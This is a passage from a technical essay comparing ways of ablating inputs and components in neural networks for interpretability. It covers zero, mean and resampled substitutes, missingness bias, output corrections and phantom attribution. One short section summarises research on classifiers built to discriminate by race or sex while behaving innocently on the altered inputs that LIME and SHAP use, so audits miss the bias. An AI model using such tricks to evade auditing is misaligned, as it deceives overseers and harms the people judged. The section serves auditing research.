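Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found the opposite disagreement in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They trained convolutional networks, an older design for images, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They then overwrote more and more of the networks' feature maps, grids that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. Accuracy fell significantly more when they replaced each map with its mean than with zero, even though they computed the mean separately for every location in the map. They therefore used zero in the rest of their experiments.

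Morcos and colleagues note that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes is likely to do a lot of damage, and in their networks the mean may have been the rarer value. The networks used ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit that doesn't detect its pattern outputs zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.5, which it never outputs, so substituting the mean changes its output on every image, while substituting zero changes it on only 10%. If the experimenter sets a hundred such units to their means, all of them are slightly active at once, a pattern that no photograph would produce.

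This is a reason to use zero on units that are usually off, but not on word embeddings, because embeddings don't pass through a ReLU first and a zero vector isn't their resting state.

### Experiments in which the two agreed

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models prompts containing examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by an unfinished sum such as 3+3=. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7 instead of 6. With sixteen examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time.

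The researchers then overwrote the outputs of six of the model's 672 attention heads. They tried replacing them with zero, with their mean over 100 ordinary-addition prompts, and with their values from a matching ordinary-addition prompt. In all three cases, off-by-one answers fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum on 100% of the prompts. This is strong evidence that the heads add the extra one, because the model could still do the rest of the calculation without their usual outputs. As a control, the researchers also overwrote six randomly chosen heads with values from a matching prompt, which made little difference.

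The choice of reference set probably explains why the mean agreed with zero here. Ordinary addition has no extra one, so a mean over ordinary prompts doesn't contain the signal to add it. If Ye and colleagues had averaged over off-by-one prompts instead, every prompt would have contained that signal, and the mean might well have kept it. The forum experiment took its mean in this second way, from inputs that all had the property under study. Ye and colleagues also found that copying the outputs of these six heads and three others into an unrelated prompt pushed the model's answer up by one, which suggests that the signal is fairly general.

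Li and Subramani (2026) make the broadest comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested five language models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task they identified a circuit, the parts of the network that appear most responsible for the model's answers. They overwrote each circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on its own task and on the other five. For mean substitution, they averaged separately at each position over altered prompts with a different correct answer.

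For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks (the small networks that process each position separately), the drop in accuracy under zero substitution had a correlation of 0.97 with the drop under mean substitution. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers selected the neurons.

A correlation could be this high even if one substitute always did more damage than the other, so the averages matter too. The researchers computed how much more accuracy a model lost from ablating a circuit than from ablating an equally large random set of parts, as a share of its original accuracy. For heads and MLP blocks chosen by their main selection method, the average was 0.56 with zero and 0.59 with the mean. The largest differences were in neuron circuits from two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, where the figures were 0.48 with zero and 0.39 with the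 mean for one version, and 0.49 and 0.36 for the other.

This is reassuring for conclusions about whole circuits, but I don't expect it to settle much about smaller groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for addition contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model that loses nearly all of its MLP blocks will probably fail whatever replaces them. A correlation across many such ablations can also be high even when the two substitutes give sharply different results for a particular head, as they did in the forum experiment.

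### Choosing between them

The main practical advantage of zero is that it needs no reference set. Park and colleagues used it to find which attention heads a model needs for mathematical reasoning, because their problems varied so widely in length and content that a suitable reference set was hard to build. They accept that the mean is often preferable when prompts follow a fixed template.

Park and colleagues also argue against mean substitution from a pilot experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared five heads that their analysis linked to reasoning with five that it linked to the model before its reasoning training. Mean substitution barely distinguished the two sets, because applying it to either one reduced the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50.

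This argument is weak because the two sets may have mattered about equally. Separating two groups doesn't make a substitute more accurate, and choosing a substitute because it separates them risks selecting for the expected result. Zero substitution did separate the two kinds of head in the main experiment, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect. On the same competition, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the others lowered it further, to 53.0. These groups had between about five and ten heads each, so a difference in size could also have contributed.

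A third group of heads shows how hard it can be to interpret a large effect from zeroing. When the researchers zeroed heads that they had linked to trivia questions, the same model scored 0 on all four of its tests, including a multiple-choice science test on which guessing alone should earn some points. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, so the result is weak evidence of what those heads contribute to mathematics. In a version of the model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the equivalent heads lowered the competition score only from 81.9 to 79.5. Park and colleagues rightly treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

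Zero also has a natural meaning for attention heads that it lacks for input embeddings. A head adds its output to a running vector, so zeroing that output removes the head's contribution and leaves those of the other components in place. An input embedding is where that vector starts, so zeroing it can leave the first layer with nothing to process. Even for internal components, Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

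Mean substitution is better suited to explaining why a network behaves differently on different inputs. It keeps the constants that the network relies on, and its results don't depend on where training stored them. But they do depend on the reference set, and if every reference input shares a real cause, the mean can hide it. The mean can also be a value unfamiliar to the network. In OmniTrace's comparison on text, for instance, mean embeddings did far more damage than blank tokens.

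For most questions about input groups, I would start with the mean, take it from inputs in which the suspected cause varies, and measure agreement on individual inputs as well as the rate. Zero is then a useful second test. If zero has a large effect and the mean has almost none, the network may depend on something that all the reference inputs share, or the zero itself may disrupt it. Taking the mean from a different reference set can help distinguish these cases. In the French example, the mean would show an effect if the reference set included other languages. If the mean has almost no effect with any plausible reference set, the damage more likely comes from the zero.

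If mean substitution does damage and zero substitution does not, the first thing to check is whether the group is often at or near zero in normal use, as it was in the ReLU networks. Agreement between the two is more reassuring, but the squared example shows that both can be wrong, particularly when the group's mean is close to zero. The two substitutions are then nearly the same intervention, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

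## How do inputs unlike the training data distort the result?

Ablating a group of embeddings can change a network's behaviour in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information the group carried about the particular input. Spoofing is the effect of the false or incoherent signal added by the vectors that replace the group, since the network responds to those too.

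Suppose a robot's wrist camera shows a cup on the left, and an experimenter spoofs the camera's input by replacing its embeddings with those from a scene where the cup is on the right. The robot may reach to the right, as it would in the other scene. But if an overhead camera still shows the cup on the left, the two views conflict, and the arm may do something it would do in neither scene. Li and Janson explain that conflicting signals can produce internal activity that never occurred in training, so the network was never trained to respond sensibly to it.

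They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. It gives class 1 a probability of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. To compare outputs they use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far probabilities Q lie from probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c))

The sum runs over the classes c. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each class a probability of 0.5, and the divergence from its original output would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it gives the wrong class a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, the divergence is 0.64 nats for the even split and 4.50 nats for the wrong value.

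How much spoofing counts depends on the behaviour measure, because log-probabilities penalise confident errors heavily while agreement counts all errors equally. If the two inputs are equally common, resampling draws the wrong input half the time, so the average divergence is 2.25 nats, about 3.5 times what hedging would give. But the predicted class still agrees with the original on 50% of inputs, the same rate as random guessing.

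Li and Janson point out that replacing a group with any value chosen independently of the input removes all the information the group carried about that input. If two such values have different effects, the difference must come from spoofing, so they search for the constant that does the least damage. They took their measurements on internal components, but their definition also covers token embeddings.

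Under this definition, losing a constant unexpectedly counts as spoofing rather than deletion, because a constant carries no information about which input the network received. In the earlier gripper example, setting the camera's embedding to zero removed the steady 5 that the camera normally supplied, so the gripper never closed.

### Blacked-out photographs

The clearest early evidence of spoofing comes from raw pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used the term missingness bias for the systematic errors that appear when a substitute replaces missing features. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With half of each photograph covered, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered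 black squares look a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to their pattern.

The choice of which squares to black out made surprisingly little difference. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers first covered the parts that mattered least, according to a map of each region's influence on a ResNet-50's output. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

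Changing the colour didn't solve the problem either. The results were much the same with the data set's average colour, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since the blurred photographs were still roughly recognisable.

Jain and colleagues then removed the embeddings of the covered patches entirely, which is possible because a vision transformer's attention layers accept any number of patch embeddings. The remaining embeddings kept their original positions. This left no substitute values to distort the result, and the missing patches took no share of the attention. Their transformer, ViT-S, still spread its predictions across the classes and often kept its original answer when large parts of the image were missing.

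The comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from leaving patches out. The researchers therefore also tested ViT-S on the blacked-out photographs. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so some of the improvement came from the transformer itself. Leaving patches out reduced the bias further.

Retraining provides better evidence that missing patches did not disrupt ViT-S. When Jain and colleagues trained new networks with half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved almost as before. If the gaps had seriously disrupted the original transformer, training on them should have helped. Both networks are small by current standards, with 26 million and 22 million parameters, so a larger or more specialised transformer may not be as tolerant.

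A large spoofing effect can also make important and unimportant groups look alike. The researchers ranked image regions with LIME, which DeYoung and colleagues used to rank tokens. For ResNet-50, rankings made with different fill colours agreed with each other little more than random rankings did. The researchers then blacked out the top regions from four rankings: ResNet-50's own, one from a second ResNet-50 trained with a different seed, one from ViT-S and a random one. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. When patches were left out of ViT-S's input instead, ViT-S's own ranking changed its predictions fastest, as it should.

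One of their tests resembles ablating a meaningful group. They trained both kinds of network to list the objects in a picture, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs. ResNet-50's list of the other objects changed more than ViT-S's did. Part of this change could come from losing the information the people provided, since a person holding something up on a tennis court is good evidence of a racket. But the black shapes left in their place probably caused at least some of it, given how ResNet-50 behaved on the ImageNet photographs.

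### Measuring the shift

A shift towards crosswords is obvious, but smaller shifts need a number. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the KL divergence between the classes that a network predicts on ablated inputs and those that it predicts on clean ones:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of ablated inputs. Suppose a network classifies half of a set of brain scans as tumour and half as healthy. After ablation, it classifies 20% as tumour and 80% as healthy. The bias is

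0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 ≈ 0.19 nats

If the shares had stayed the same, the bias would be 0.

Errors in opposite directions cancel, so an ablation can do harm and still produce a bias of 0. The gripper's rate of closing stayed unchanged for the same reason.

A large bias doesn't prove spoofing either, because deletion alone can produce one. Suppose 60% of the clean scans are healthy, and an ablation removes everything that distinguishes one scan from another. The network's best possible response is to give every scan a 60% probability of being healthy. The predicted class is then healthy every time, and the bias is ln(1 / 0.6), or 0.51 nats. This shift appears because the formula uses only the most probable class. Averaging the predicted probabilities would show no shift.

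*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) finds that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods create. If an ablation lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, then 0.6 may not be how likely the answer is given the remaining evidence.

### Correcting the outputs

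Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, even when it was given only part of the relevant region. But when they blacked out strips elsewhere in the scan, its prediction changed to healthy, although the tumour was still visible. Predictions on other scans also moved towards healthy, even when the researchers avoided blacking out the central patches, where tumours were most likely.

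Simple deletion is an unlikely explanation because the tumour is visible, though regions that look irrelevant to a person may have mattered to this network. Either way, the example shows that using a transformer does not prevent the problem if the experimenter fills the gaps with black.

Their remedy leaves the network as it is and adjusts its outputs. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. The correction multiplies the vector of logits z by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

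corrected z = Wz + b

To fit W and b, the researchers run the network on pairs of clean and ablated inputs. They treat the class predicted on the clean input as the correct label for the ablated one and minimise the standard classification loss. The brain-scan data has four classes (three types of tumour and none), so the correction has only 16 weights and 4 offsets. The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and it takes a few seconds at most. Bias grows as more features are removed, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction removed.

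The method was tested on raw inputs from eight medical data sets. For three image sets, black patches replaced the missing ones in the input to a vision transformer. For two sets of exam questions, a placeholder string replaced the missing words in the input to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For three tables of patient data, averages filled the gaps, and the model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. The table gives the bias for one image set and one set of patient data.

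| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer measurements |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Alternative substitute | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Built-in handling of missing inputs | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retraining on ablated inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Linear correction | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

For the X-rays, "built-in handling" means hiding the missing patches from the attention layers, which is similar to Jain and colleagues' method of leaving them out. It reduced the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150. Leaving patches out therefore does not always remove most of the bias, and it may work less well when a network has learned from very uniform images, such as X-rays. For the breast cancer data, XGBoost's own treatment of missing values more than doubled the bias.

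The linear correction wasn't always the best method. Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007, but left much more bias on the exam questions, at 0.17 and 0.15. The comparison is also slightly unfair to retraining, because the researchers retrained one network for all amounts of missing data but fitted a separate linear correction for each amount. A single correction for all amounts typically did worse than retraining.

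### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact of the model's output space". The fact that such a small correction works is good evidence that useful information often survives to the logits. If the network had lost all the information that distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue, no choice of W and b could recover it.

But the success of a linear correction doesn't show where the distortion begins. A black patch could disrupt every layer from the first onward and still shift the final logits by roughly the same amount on every input. A linear correction would then work well despite large changes in the internal processing. This matters only to someone who wants to know how the network reached its prediction.

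Missingness bias is also a weak measure of success. For example, a network might originally classify 100 scans as tumour and 100 as healthy. If the corrected network classifies 55 of the first hundred and 45 of the second as tumour, each class still has a 50% share and the missingness bias is exactly 0, but only 55% of the classifications match the originals. Accuracy would be more informative, and the researchers write that the correction improved it at every level of ablation. They also describe the accuracy before and after as "comparable", so the improvement was probably modest in at least some cases.

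More seriously for ablation experiments, the correction could hide real effects. It is trained to reproduce the prediction on the clean input, so anything that restores that prediction counts as an improvement, including new ways of using the remaining evidence.

Suppose a classifier computes the score 3A − B and predicts a tumour when the score is above 0. A and B are each −1 or +1, and B equals A on 90% of scans. On complete inputs, the prediction always follows A. Setting A to 0 changes the score to −B, so the prediction matches the original on only 10% of scans. The best linear correction reverses the sign of the score, which raises agreement to 90% and shrinks the measured effect of removing A from 90 percentage points to 10.

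The uncorrected result was informative, because the network does depend on A to outweigh B. The original classifier counted B as evidence against a tumour, but the corrected one counts it as evidence for one. In effect, the experimenter has tested a different classifier, which learned during the correction to use B as a substitute for A.

This example is extreme. The corrections in the paper were less able to do this because the researchers fitted them to random selections of features, so they couldn't compensate for the loss of one particular feature. The danger is greater when an experimenter has only a few large groups and fits a correction to the ablation of each. It is safer to fit the correction to ablations of the other groups, and to report the effect both with and without it.

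Sridhar and colleagues also found that, after correction, removing the top-ranked features of a brain scan lowered the predicted probability less, which they interpret as greater robustness. But DeYoung and colleagues use the same measure, which they call "comprehensiveness", and treat a large drop as a sign that the ranking found what the model used. We would expect a smaller drop whether the correction had removed an artefact or hidden the model's dependence on those features.

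In their case study, the correction changed how much weight LIME gave to each word of a medical question for the language model GPT-4o-mini. Words such as "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained weight. Hematuria is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs among the answers. The new ranking is more medically plausible, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because a model can answer correctly for reasons that a doctor would find strange. The researchers call for further tests.

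### Credit for data that nobody observed

Substitutes can also distort explanations when data is missing for ordinary reasons. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a small transformer that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model turns each of six types of data into one input embedding. Kamalov took four of these types (MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal-fluid tests and a genetic test) and hid every combination of them for 307 participants with complete records.

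Kamalov then calculated how much each type of data contributed to each prediction. The method, Shapley values, averages the change in the prediction when one type of data joins every possible combination of the others. A type of data that nobody observed can still receive credit, because the network responds to whatever represents it. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as a share:

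phantom share = total size of the contributions from absent data / total size of all contributions

The formula uses the absolute value of each contribution. If memory tests contribute +0.12, age contributes +0.04 and an absent PET scan contributes −0.04, the phantom share is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%.

The study compared five ways of handling missing data. Three fill in feature values before the embedding step, using averages, averages with a flag that marks the data as missing, or several plausible values predicted from the observed data. The other two either replace the input embedding with a learned placeholder or omit the embedding. The table shows the average phantom share for each method, measured against two references.

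| Treatment of absent data | Reference: average input | Reference: sample of real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0% | 17.8% |
| Averages and a flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Several predicted draws | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Embedding left out | 19.0% | 13.1% |

With the sample of real participants as the reference, phantom attribution made up 12% to 23% of the total, and 28% to 45% when all four types of data were absent. The networks still predicted fairly well. With data hidden, the probability that they ranked a randomly chosen person who developed dementia above one who did not was 0.88 to 0.90, compared with about 0.91 with complete data.

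The method measures contributions from a reference, and the choice of reference can change the result completely. If the substitute and the reference are both the average, swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the share of credit that goes to absent data (the phantom share) is 0% by construction. With real participants as the reference, the same networks and substitute give a phantom share of 17.8%, so the 0% is not evidence that averages are harmless. The hints that all read "B" gave a zero effect because swapping one for another also changed nothing. Kamalov recommends the sample of real participants as the default reference.

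The reason absent data receives credit when the experimenter leaves its embedding out is less obvious. Kamalov suggests that absence may be informative, because in the wider study the decision to perform a PET scan or a spinal-fluid test depended on the site, the phase of the study and the participant's consent. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the networks trained on participants with complete records and, for this treatment, the training procedure hid data at random. Absence during training was therefore unrelated to who would develop dementia.

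Another possibility is that a good predictor infers something about a missing test from the results it has. A person with poor memory scores is more likely than average to have amyloid deposits in the brain. A network that has learned this should predict a higher risk without a scan than it would on average with scans from randomly chosen participants. The method attributes that difference to the absent scan, although the evidence came from the memory test. This would also help explain why the predicted draws, which use the observed data to fill the gaps, had the highest phantom share. If so, some phantom attribution reflects sensible inference, and the share is only an upper limit on the distortion.

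### Networks that behave differently on altered inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could also create this distortion deliberately. They built classifiers that made decisions about real records purely on the basis of race or sex, but used a harmless feature whenever a record looked altered. Because LIME and SHAP (a related method based on Shapley values) work by altering records and observing the outputs, their explanations pointed to the harmless feature and did not identify race or sex as important.

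The deception was possible because altered records are often easy to recognise. When Slack and colleagues plotted criminal-justice records in two dimensions, the versions that LIME had altered were clearly separate from the real ones. SHAP filled the gaps with more realistic values, typical of the data, but this did not prevent the problem because individually ordinary values can still form a combination that never occurs in a real record.

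Few developers have a reason to build such a classifier, but an auditor can't assume that none will, particularly if the developer knows which substitute the audit will use. Auditors therefore also need evidence from unaltered inputs. On real records, the most extreme of these classifiers labelled all African-American defendants, and only those defendants, high-risk, which counting its decisions by race would have revealed.

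## Which substitutes come closer to removing only the information?

A perfect substitute would remove what a group conveys about the current input and add nothing of its own. No known substitute does this in every network. The alternatives to zero and the mean also measure different things, so the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to find out.

| Method | What the network receives | Main cost | Question it answers |
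|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or attention masking | Nothing in the group's place | Very little, if the network accepts gaps | What happens if the group was never there? |
| Blank placeholder | Blank text, black frames or silence of equal length | Very little | What happens if the group is there but empty? |
| Gaussian noise | The original embeddings plus random numbers | Very little | Does the behaviour survive corruption of the group? |
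| Resampling | The group's real value from another input | Several runs per input | Does it matter which of its usual values the group has? |
| Matched counterfactual | The group's value from an input that differs in one respect | Someone has to construct the pairs | Does that one difference matter? |
| Conditional imputation | Values that fit the remaining groups | A model of the data, and several runs per input | Does the group add anything to what the others convey? |
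| Optimal constant | One fitted value | Thousands of runs to fit it | How little damage can the loss of the group do? |
| Training with masked groups | A gap of a kind that was common in training | A new training run | How well does a network that has practised with gaps manage without the group? |

### Deleting, masking and blanking

Attention masking stops other positions from attending to the removed tokens in any layer. It keeps every token in place, whereas deletion shifts later text. Masked tokens receive no attention, unlike zeroed ones, and their share goes to the remaining tokens. If a passage used to receive 60% of a head's attention, masking it multiplies the weight of every other token by 2.5, so masking still changes more than the missing content.

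In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing the same words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language networks, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For each task, they trained ten copies of each network with different random seeds, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy.

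Attention masking and the mask token (a special placeholder) did the least damage. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion scored up to 4.7 percentage points below attention masking. With BERT on the same reviews, the zero vector scored up to 10.5 points below the mask token. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging the predictions regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method. The same words were missing each time, so these differences must come from the removal method.

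The mask token's success may not carry over to current chat models. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict words hidden by that token, whereas most chat models learned to predict the next token and have no equivalent. Their nearest option is blank text, which did far less damage than mean embeddings in the OmniTrace comparison on text. Masking also fell short on chest X-rays, where it removed little of the missingness bias.

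Masking a whole hint also removes any sign that one was given, whereas replacing only its text with blanks leaves the label "Hint:" in place. If a model becomes more cautious whenever it receives a hint, whatever the hint says, masking would change its behaviour but blanks might not.

### Adding noise

Researchers sometimes look for where a language model stores a fact by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the fact's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about which city it is in. Li and Janson tested a version in which the noise added to each coordinate has three times that coordinate's standard deviation across ordinary tokens.

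Even this much noise leaves some information about the original embedding. Take embeddings of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.1, as in the earlier calculations. Their deviations from the mean have an average squared length of 0.9, so the noise has a squared length of about 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The noisy vector has a length of about √(1 + 8.1), or 3.0, so its cosine with the original embedding is about 1/3. Its cosine with a typical other token's embedding is only about 0.03. The original token is therefore the best match, and a network could in principle recover it.

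With noise, the output can thus still depend on the old content, and the new vector is unlike any real token. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that adding noise to token embeddings, like setting them to zero, can push a model far off-distribution.

Li and Janson compared noise with a fitted constant on the input embeddings of GPT-2-XL. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% with the original subject, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The higher probability with noise than with the constant is what we would expect if noise leaves part of the subject in place.

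However, they had fitted the constant for a different purpose, which was to maximise how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the original output of some internal layers. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the probability, while no block of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. The fitting favours large recoveries, so the 42.6% is weak evidence by itself. The results for blocks centred on layers 15 to 23 are more convincing, because average recovery there fell from 7.0% to 1.7% even though the fitting pushed it upwards.

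### Values from other inputs

Resampling gives the group a value that it actually takes, with a normal length and direction. This avoids the blended vectors that averaging produces, and it gave the right answer in the squared example, where zero and the mean both failed. Each draw can have a different effect, so the experimenter needs to average the effect over several draws for each input.

The drawn value also has to fit the position it goes into. Li and Janson ablated internal components on two sets of prompts. In one set, every prompt has the same form, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", and only the noun and the years change. In the other, the sentences have different structures, so a draw can put one word's representation where the network would normally represent a different part of speech. Resampling did relatively little damage in the first set but a lot in the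 second. For input groups, it is therefore safer to exchange whole passages of the same length, or images from the same camera, than scattered tokens.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that values from other inputs usually did the most damage. They replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, to 50% with means, and to between 18% and 27% with the neurons' values on random characters, random tokens or generated text. None of these inputs was ordinary text, which might have done less harm.

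Setting each neuron to its most common value, called its peak, gave 51%, slightly better than the mean. Most of the neurons had values spread evenly around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero were often nearly equal. The ranking of substitutes also changed between models. In RoBERTa with 90% of the attention neurons replaced, values from random tokens gave a lower loss than zero, the mean or the peak, although the network barely worked with any of the four.

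These experiments concern internal neurons. For word embeddings, the equivalent of the peak would be the embedding of a very common token, such as a comma. Although the network often receives this embedding, using it to replace a hundred others in a row would produce a string of commas, which is an unusual input.

### Changing one thing at a time

A matched counterfactual is a second input that differs from the original only in the respect under study. The experimenter replaces the group's original value with its value from this second input. For instance, to test whether a robot's controller uses the camera to locate a cup, someone could photograph the same table with only the cup moved. Ye and colleagues used matched prompts in their off-by-one addition experiment to isolate the extra one in each sum.

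The choice of matched prompt determines what the experiment tests. One well-studied prompt mentions Alice and Bob, then describes Alice giving a bone to someone, and the model should continue with "Bob". Li and Janson give an example of a matched prompt in which Charlie and David take the same roles, so the correct continuation is "David". Miller and colleagues describe a version with three different names, so no answer stands out. Values from the Charlie prompt insert evidence for a wrong answer, while values from the three-name prompt mostly remove the repetition that identifies the right one. A larger effect with the Charlie prompt could therefore be due to spoofing.

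A matched but neutral substitute is better for measuring the effect of removing information. If a prompt describes a conflict that began in 1889, the model should give an end year whose last two digits are above 89. Researchers replace 1889 with 1801, which makes nearly every two-digit ending acceptable, so the substitute doesn't favour a particular wrong answer.

Some questions have no convenient match. Inserting "not" into "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most positions would receive the representation of a neighbouring word. Reversing the order of two driving directions causes a similar problem. Li and Janson also point out that building a match takes human ingenuity for each new task, which makes the method hard to apply to ordinary text.

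### Should the substitute fit the remaining groups?

Conditional imputation replaces the ablated group with values that are plausible given the other groups, which avoids contradictions such as two cameras showing different scenes. Resampling, which statisticians call marginal replacement, draws from all the values the group takes, regardless of the other groups. Researchers have argued for years about which method is right.

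Suppose a robot has two sensors, A and B, on the same joint. Each outputs −1 or +1, their values always match, and the network's output is A. If B is +1, the only plausible value for A is +1, so conditional imputation replaces A with the value it already had, and the measured effect of ablating A is zero. The same happens when B is ablated, so the experimenter can't tell which sensor the network uses.

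Resampling A gives it the wrong sign half the time. Agreement with the original output falls to 50%, while resampling B changes nothing, so resampling correctly identifies A as the input that drives the output. But half of the draws make the two readings disagree, which never happened in training.

The problem also occurs when A and B match on most inputs but not all. If they match on 90%, a value of A drawn conditional on B matches the original A with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Ablating A then has an effect of 18 percentage points with conditional imputation and 50 with resampling.

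The unfamiliar pairs do no harm here because the network ignores B. They matter more if we consider every network that computes

output = wA + (1 − w)B

When A and B are equal, the output is the same for any w, so the training data can't determine w, which may depend on the random initialization. Resampling A changes the output by a magnitude of 2w whenever the drawn value has the opposite sign to the original. The result therefore depends on w, even though w never affected the network's behaviour on a real input.

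Janzing and colleagues favour marginal replacement because it acts as an intervention. The statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch object to shuffling correlated features independently, because it forces a model to predict where it had no data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it respects the correlations among features. The dispute remains open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions when auditing predictions from US census data.

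Marginal replacement is better suited to finding what a network's behaviour depends on, because the weight w is a real property of the network and would start to matter if one sensor failed. Conditional imputation is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a second sensor adds information. Its result of zero is correct for that question, but is easy to misread as evidence that the network ignores the sensor.

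Conditional imputation also needs a good model of the data, which can be hard to obtain. If a language model proposed words with exactly the right probabilities, and the classifier were accurate, averaging over the proposals would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. Yet this method was often the least accurate in Hase and colleagues' comparison. The proposals were probably poor, since few words are left to predict from when most of a sentence is missing.

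### The constant that does the least damage

Since differences in damage between fixed values can only come from spoofing, Li and Janson look for the value r with the lowest average loss:

loss(r) = E[ D( f(x) ‖ f(x with group G set to r) ) ]

r\* = the value of r with the smallest loss

Here f(x) is the network's original output and D is the KL divergence. The comparison is with the network's own predictions rather than the correct answers.

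No substitute that is independent of the input can do better. Suppose the experimenter draws the substitute R at random, without looking at x. Because R and x are independent, we can fix each value of R first and average over the inputs, which gives loss(R), and then average over the draws:

expected loss = E[loss(R)] ≥ loss(r\*)

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest value it could include. R is constant in zero and mean substitution, and in resampling it follows the distribution of the group's real values. Conditional imputation and matched counterfactuals use information about x, so they can have a lower loss than r\*.

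The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where the output is a linear function of the group and the loss is squared error. The coefficients may vary with the rest of the input, as long as they are independent of the group. Real networks are usually far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

Using the optimal constant resolves the problem in both earlier examples. In the gripper example, any constant for A between 3 and 7 leaves every decision unchanged, so the effect of A is zero. For B, every constant gives 50% agreement, so its effect of 50 percentage points is due to deletion alone. In the example where the output is a², setting a to −1 or +1 gives an output of 1 on every input, so the effect of a is also zero.

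Substituting this constant, like substituting the mean, tests only whether the network depends on what varies between prompts. If every prompt begins with "Answer in French", the optimal constant can be the embeddings of that instruction, and substituting them would have no effect even if the network depends on the instruction.

### Results from GPT-2-small

Li and Janson tested the idea in 2024 on the language model GPT-2-small. They used the prompts about two people and a gift, and ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in turn. For the median component, ablating with the optimal constant had 11.1% of the effect of ablating with zero, 33.0% of the effect of using the mean and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. They argue that spoofing caused the rest of each effect, which is about two thirds for the mean and almost nine tenths for zero.

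The comparison with matched prompts is less clear. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant had 88.9% of the effect of substituting a value from a matched prompt. But the average effect was 0.0296 with matched prompts and only 0.0035 with the optimal constant, so a few components must have had very large effects with matched prompts. These may be the ones that carry names, since a matched prompt would make them pass on the wrong name.

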